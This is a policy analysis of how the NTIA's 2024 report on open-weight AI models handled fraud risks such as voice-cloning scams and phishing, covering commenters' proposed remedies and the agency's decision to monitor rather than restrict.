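A provider that bans scam accounts can detect some fraud, but the number of bans doesn't show how much fraud it prevents or how much open weights weaken the bans' effect. For example, if a company banned 200 scammers, 150 might open new accounts or go to a competitor, 30 might switch to downloaded models and 20 might give up. Open weights would then weaken the effect of the bans in at most 30 cases, and in fewer if some of those 30 would otherwise have gone to a competitor too.

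Experiments on phishing emails have a different limit, which is that they don't measure how well a provider's monitoring stops fraud. A provider is most likely to notice a campaign after hundreds of messages, but these experiments count how many volunteers click on a link in an AI-written message. If a hosted model wrote the messages, a high click rate shows that a fraudster doesn't need open weights to write a persuasive email, and if an open-weight model wrote them, it shows that a downloaded model is good enough. To isolate the effect of open weights, researchers would have to compare whole campaigns with the same budget, some on hosted models whose providers can ban the user and some on downloaded models.

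The NTIA cited no such comparison in its July 2024 discussion of cyberattacks. It wrote that help with phishing and social engineering might be the most significant near-term cyber risk from open weights, and cited a January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But the lines it quoted are about AI in general and don't separate open models from hosted ones. The NTIA concluded that the marginal cybersecurity risk of open weights was still unclear.

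## What remedies did commenters propose, and what did the NTIA decide?

To run the grandson scam with an open-weight model, a fraudster needs someone to release the model, a site to download it from, a computer to run it on, a phone line and a victim who pays. Commenters proposed remedies for most of these stages, usually to address misuse in general rather than fraud specifically. The table shows what each remedy could do about a voice model that the fraudster has already downloaded.

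| Where it acts | Proposal | Effect on a downloaded voice model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | API access instead of weights (Transformative Futures Institute, RAND); staged release (Barrett) | None, though it could keep better models from him later |
| Hosting platform | Gating, warnings and removal (Hugging Face) | Fewer new downloads, but his copy still works |
| Licence | Bans on unlawful or misleading uses (Stability AI) | Little, since he can ignore it |
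| Deployed service | Filters and watermarks (Stability AI) | None if he runs the model himself |
| Channel | Detection by online platforms (Stability AI) | Can still work, but not on a phone call |
| Offender | Laws against fraud (Stability AI) | Still apply, if the police can find him |

### Restricting release

The Transformative Futures Institute wanted developers to offer "structured access", usually through an API, so they could keep blocking misuse. RAND told the NTIA that this approach offers many of the benefits of open weights with less of the risk. Barrett suggested a staged release, where developers would start with restricted access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a long enough period. The NTIA also considered mandatory versions of these ideas, export controls, and outright bans.

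With structured access, a voice-cloning company can check for consent and ban scammers. Staged release is less suited to fraud, because a trial period reveals only the harm that someone traces back to the model. If a victim never learns which software produced the voice on the phone, the trial can seem harmless even though the model was used for fraud.

Some commenters also objected to restrictions. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Abundance Institute raised First Amendment concerns, and the Abundance Institute argued that people have a protected speech interest in publishing weights. The software company Databricks thought developers should be free to release even the most advanced models, and that the biggest risks would come from prohibiting open weights. The NTIA added that a US restriction would leave the risks in place if other countries with capable developers didn't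 adopt one too.

Even the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which called the biological risks grave, wanted the government only to prepare export controls in case they became necessary.

### Removing voice models from a platform

Of these commenters, Hugging Face reported the most concrete action against impersonation. It said it had acted to limit the use of models "trained to reproduce a person's voice or likeness without their consent". It didn't say how many models this involved, or whether it had removed them or only restricted access.

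The company said that a platform that discovers a problem can attach a warning, steer users towards a safer model, require people to request access (known as gating) or take the model down. Its content rules cover breaches of consent and models intended for harm. But it said that platforms like its own set rules for models rather than for what people do with them.

Platform moderation probably protects celebrities better than it protects the families that telephone scammers target. If someone uploads a model trained on three hours of an actress's interviews, a moderator can see whose voice it copies and ask whether she agreed. But a general voice-cloning model can copy almost anyone from a short sample, and it has legitimate uses, such as giving a voice back to a patient who has lost theirs. A scammer adds a grandson's voice later, on his own computer, where no moderator sees it.

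Taking a model down still makes it harder to find. GitHub told the NTIA that most online content stays obscure unless a platform helps people discover it. A removal may therefore deter an amateur who would have downloaded the model if it were easy to find, but it won't do much to stop an organised gang that shares files privately. Hugging Face acknowledged that once a model spreads by torrent, updates and removals depend on other ways of reaching its users.

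Platforms can also look for copies of a model they have removed. Hugging Face checks whether two models are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from files. But altering a file changes its hash, so a little fine-tuning would defeat this check.

### Licences and duties on deployers

In its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI described four lines of defence against misuse: the model, the deployer who offers it to the public, the user and the online platform. It said the licences for its most capable models prohibit a range of unlawful or misleading uses. The NTIA observed that such licences can be hard to enforce.

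A software licence won't deter a fraudster. It is more useful against a company that builds a voice-cloning app on an open model, because the company can be identified and has customers and a business to lose. The model's developer could tell the company to add a consent check or stop using the model.

Stability AI also expected deployers to filter harmful requests and outputs. It put invisible watermarks on images from its own API and included watermarking code by default in its open model libraries so that other deployers could do the same. A fraudster who runs his own copy has no reason to keep that code. A watermark in a cloned voice wouldn't help the victim unless something on the phone line checked for it.

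The company wanted lawmakers to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers. It argued that a researcher who only publishes a model shouldn't have to meet labelling or reporting rules meant for a finished product. It also warned against new rules that would make developers liable for what others do with their models, and preferred ordinary product liability.

Duties on deployers could help against voice-cloning apps that never ask for consent, but they do nothing about a fraudster who downloads a model for his own use, because the duties would then fall on him.

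### Calls, messages and offenders

The remaining remedies don't depend on where the model came from, so they can still work after someone has downloaded it. Stability AI wanted platforms to use watermarks, metadata and detection software to judge where content came from before spreading it. It named social media, search and streaming services, but not telephone companies. Checks by these platforms are better suited to a fake video of a politician than to a scam call, which goes straight to one person.

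It also pointed out that fraud laws apply whatever technology the offender uses. It was open to strengthening those laws if AI created new kinds of misuse or made misuse more common. Hugging Face similarly thought policy should target particular uses and apply to both open and hosted models. Neither company explained how the police would find a caller who leaves no account records with an AI provider.

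### Where fraud appears in the NTIA's report

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It grouped the risks under public safety, geopolitics, society and competition, with a further discussion of uncertainty, and gave fraud no heading of its own. The public safety chapter covers voice cloning and phishing under offensive cyber operations, as forms of social engineering. The agency also said there that help with phishing and social engineering might be the most significant near-term cyber risk.

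The NTIA gave little support for its statements about these risks. It cited an online book, the 2023 edition of *State of Open Source AI*, for the statement that open models could enable voice cloning and automated phishing. It cited three pages of the UK National Cyber Security Centre's assessment, without quoting them, for the statement about near-term risk.

The passages the NTIA did quote are about AI in general. In one, the centre wrote that AI's effect on cyber threats is "uneven". In another, about finding and exploiting software flaws, it expected any limited benefit to go mainly to attackers who were already capable. It thought shortages of expertise and money might matter less as better models "proliferate", but models can proliferate through cheap subscriptions as well as downloads. The NTIA didn't explain why it applied these statements about AI in general to open weights in particular.

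The agency was also inconsistent about its one example of a cyberattack that involved an open-weight model, Llama 2. It wrote in the main text that the model "may have helped" the attackers, but in an endnote citing the same press report, it wrote that the model "has already helped" them design their tools.

In its pages on cyber risks, the NTIA cited only one response to the consultation. It came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and concerned security flaws that deployers don't intend. The NTIA didn't cite Meta on phishing or Hugging Face on voice cloning there, although both had addressed those topics directly.

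### How the test leaves out small voice models

The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters commit 500 voice scams a year with a free voice model of 500 million parameters. A developer plans to release a general-purpose model of 20 billion parameters that copies voices slightly better, and its release would raise the total to 520.

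1. **Open weights must make a difference compared with a hosted model.** If a hosted version of the new model would check for consent and block scammers, the risk meets this condition.
2. **The risk must be greater than the risk from non-AI technology and from AI models outside the legal definition.** The small voice model is outside the definition and already accounts for 500 scams, so only the extra 20 count.
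3. **The risk must come from future models and go beyond the risk from models already released.** This again leaves 20.

The marginal risk is therefore 20 scams a year, not 520. That is a sensible basis for deciding whether to restrict the new model, since a restriction would prevent only those 20. The agency wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

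But the result is a poor measure of how much fraud open weights make possible. The 500 scams wouldn't have counted even before the small model's release, because the model was too small to be a dual-use foundation model. The NTIA knew that size was an unreliable guide. It noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, and that people can make a deepfake video on a personal computer.

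### Intimate images and political deepfakes

The NTIA didn't always apply its own size threshold, and it acknowledged that its discussion of harms to society drew on smaller models. It found that open models increase the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, compared with both closed models and older technology, because they let people produce so much of it so quickly. One of its examples was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters.

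The NTIA was less worried about political deepfakes. It wrote that open models had "introduced marginal risk" to democratic processes, but concluded that current ones "may not substantially exacerbate" the creation of deepfakes, because people could already make them with closed models. It cited the Biden robocall as an example of a fake made with a proprietary tool. It thought the risk might grow as open models improved.

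Hosted tools can already produce the fake voices used in scams, as they can political deepfakes. But like NCII, voice scams may target a private person and don't need a large audience.

The NTIA noted that the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, but it still found that open models added to the risk of NCII, partly because closed providers can more easily block such images. It could have made the same comparison for voice cloning by asking how much more easily a hosted service can stop a scam than the developer of a downloaded model can. The small size of voice models didn't rule this out, since the agency had already disregarded size for images. A more likely obstacle was a lack of evidence, since Thorn had described current abuse with open image models, but the agency cited no comparable account of scammers using open voice models.

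### The decision to monitor

The NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government not to restrict them for the time being, partly because a ban would also cut off research that could show how dangerous the models are. Instead, it recommended a programme of monitoring in three steps:

- Collect evidence, through research, audits and a set of indicators for each risk.
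- Evaluate it against thresholds, and track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.
- Act if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, by restricting access or by other means.

The agency admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

The indicators it suggested included racial bias, the ability of AI agents to manipulate their surroundings, how widely people use a system and how easily they can get dangerous materials, but none measures fraud. It came closest when it called for research into "risks of human deception". It listed better spear-phishing filters for email and support for victims of AI-generated harms as possible remedies, but nothing specific to telephone calls.

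The filters fit the NTIA's view that a risk is often best reduced outside the model, and they also fit what Kapoor and colleagues wrote about email filters.

In an appendix, the NTIA showed how monitoring might work, using weapons as its only example. Officials would track how much expertise someone needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how easily they can get the materials. A grid matches each combination to possible responses. If a person with a specialised master's degree could build a weapon with materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting the models or the materials.

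A similar grid for voice scams could track how much technical skill and recorded speech a fraudster needs. If an ordinary person could copy a voice from ten seconds of audio, the response might be to stop banks from accepting a voice as proof of identity. The agency proposed nothing of this kind, though it said its template was only an illustration.

Monitoring could in principle have covered small voice models. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the web version of the chapter's introduction, the NTIA gave the exclusion of small models as one reason for recommending monitoring. It also advised the government to develop definitions that account for a model's size, the kind of information it handles and the harm it can do.

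### Reactions and the end of the executive order

The decision gave supporters of open release much of what they had asked for. Stability AI had argued that the evidence didn't support licensing models before release, and Mozilla welcomed the agency's focus on marginal risk. For those who favoured more caution, the government kept the option of restrictions but didn't immediately require staged release or API access.

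The report advised President Biden, and less than six months later President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it. The NTIA had cited the order's provision for collecting safety-test results from developers of certain large models as an early step towards better evidence. It had also praised the order's drive to hire AI specialists, whom the government would need for monitoring. Neither effort could rely on the order after it was rescinded, so any agency that wanted to carry out the monitoring plan would have needed other authority, and would still have had to design a fraud indicator itself.
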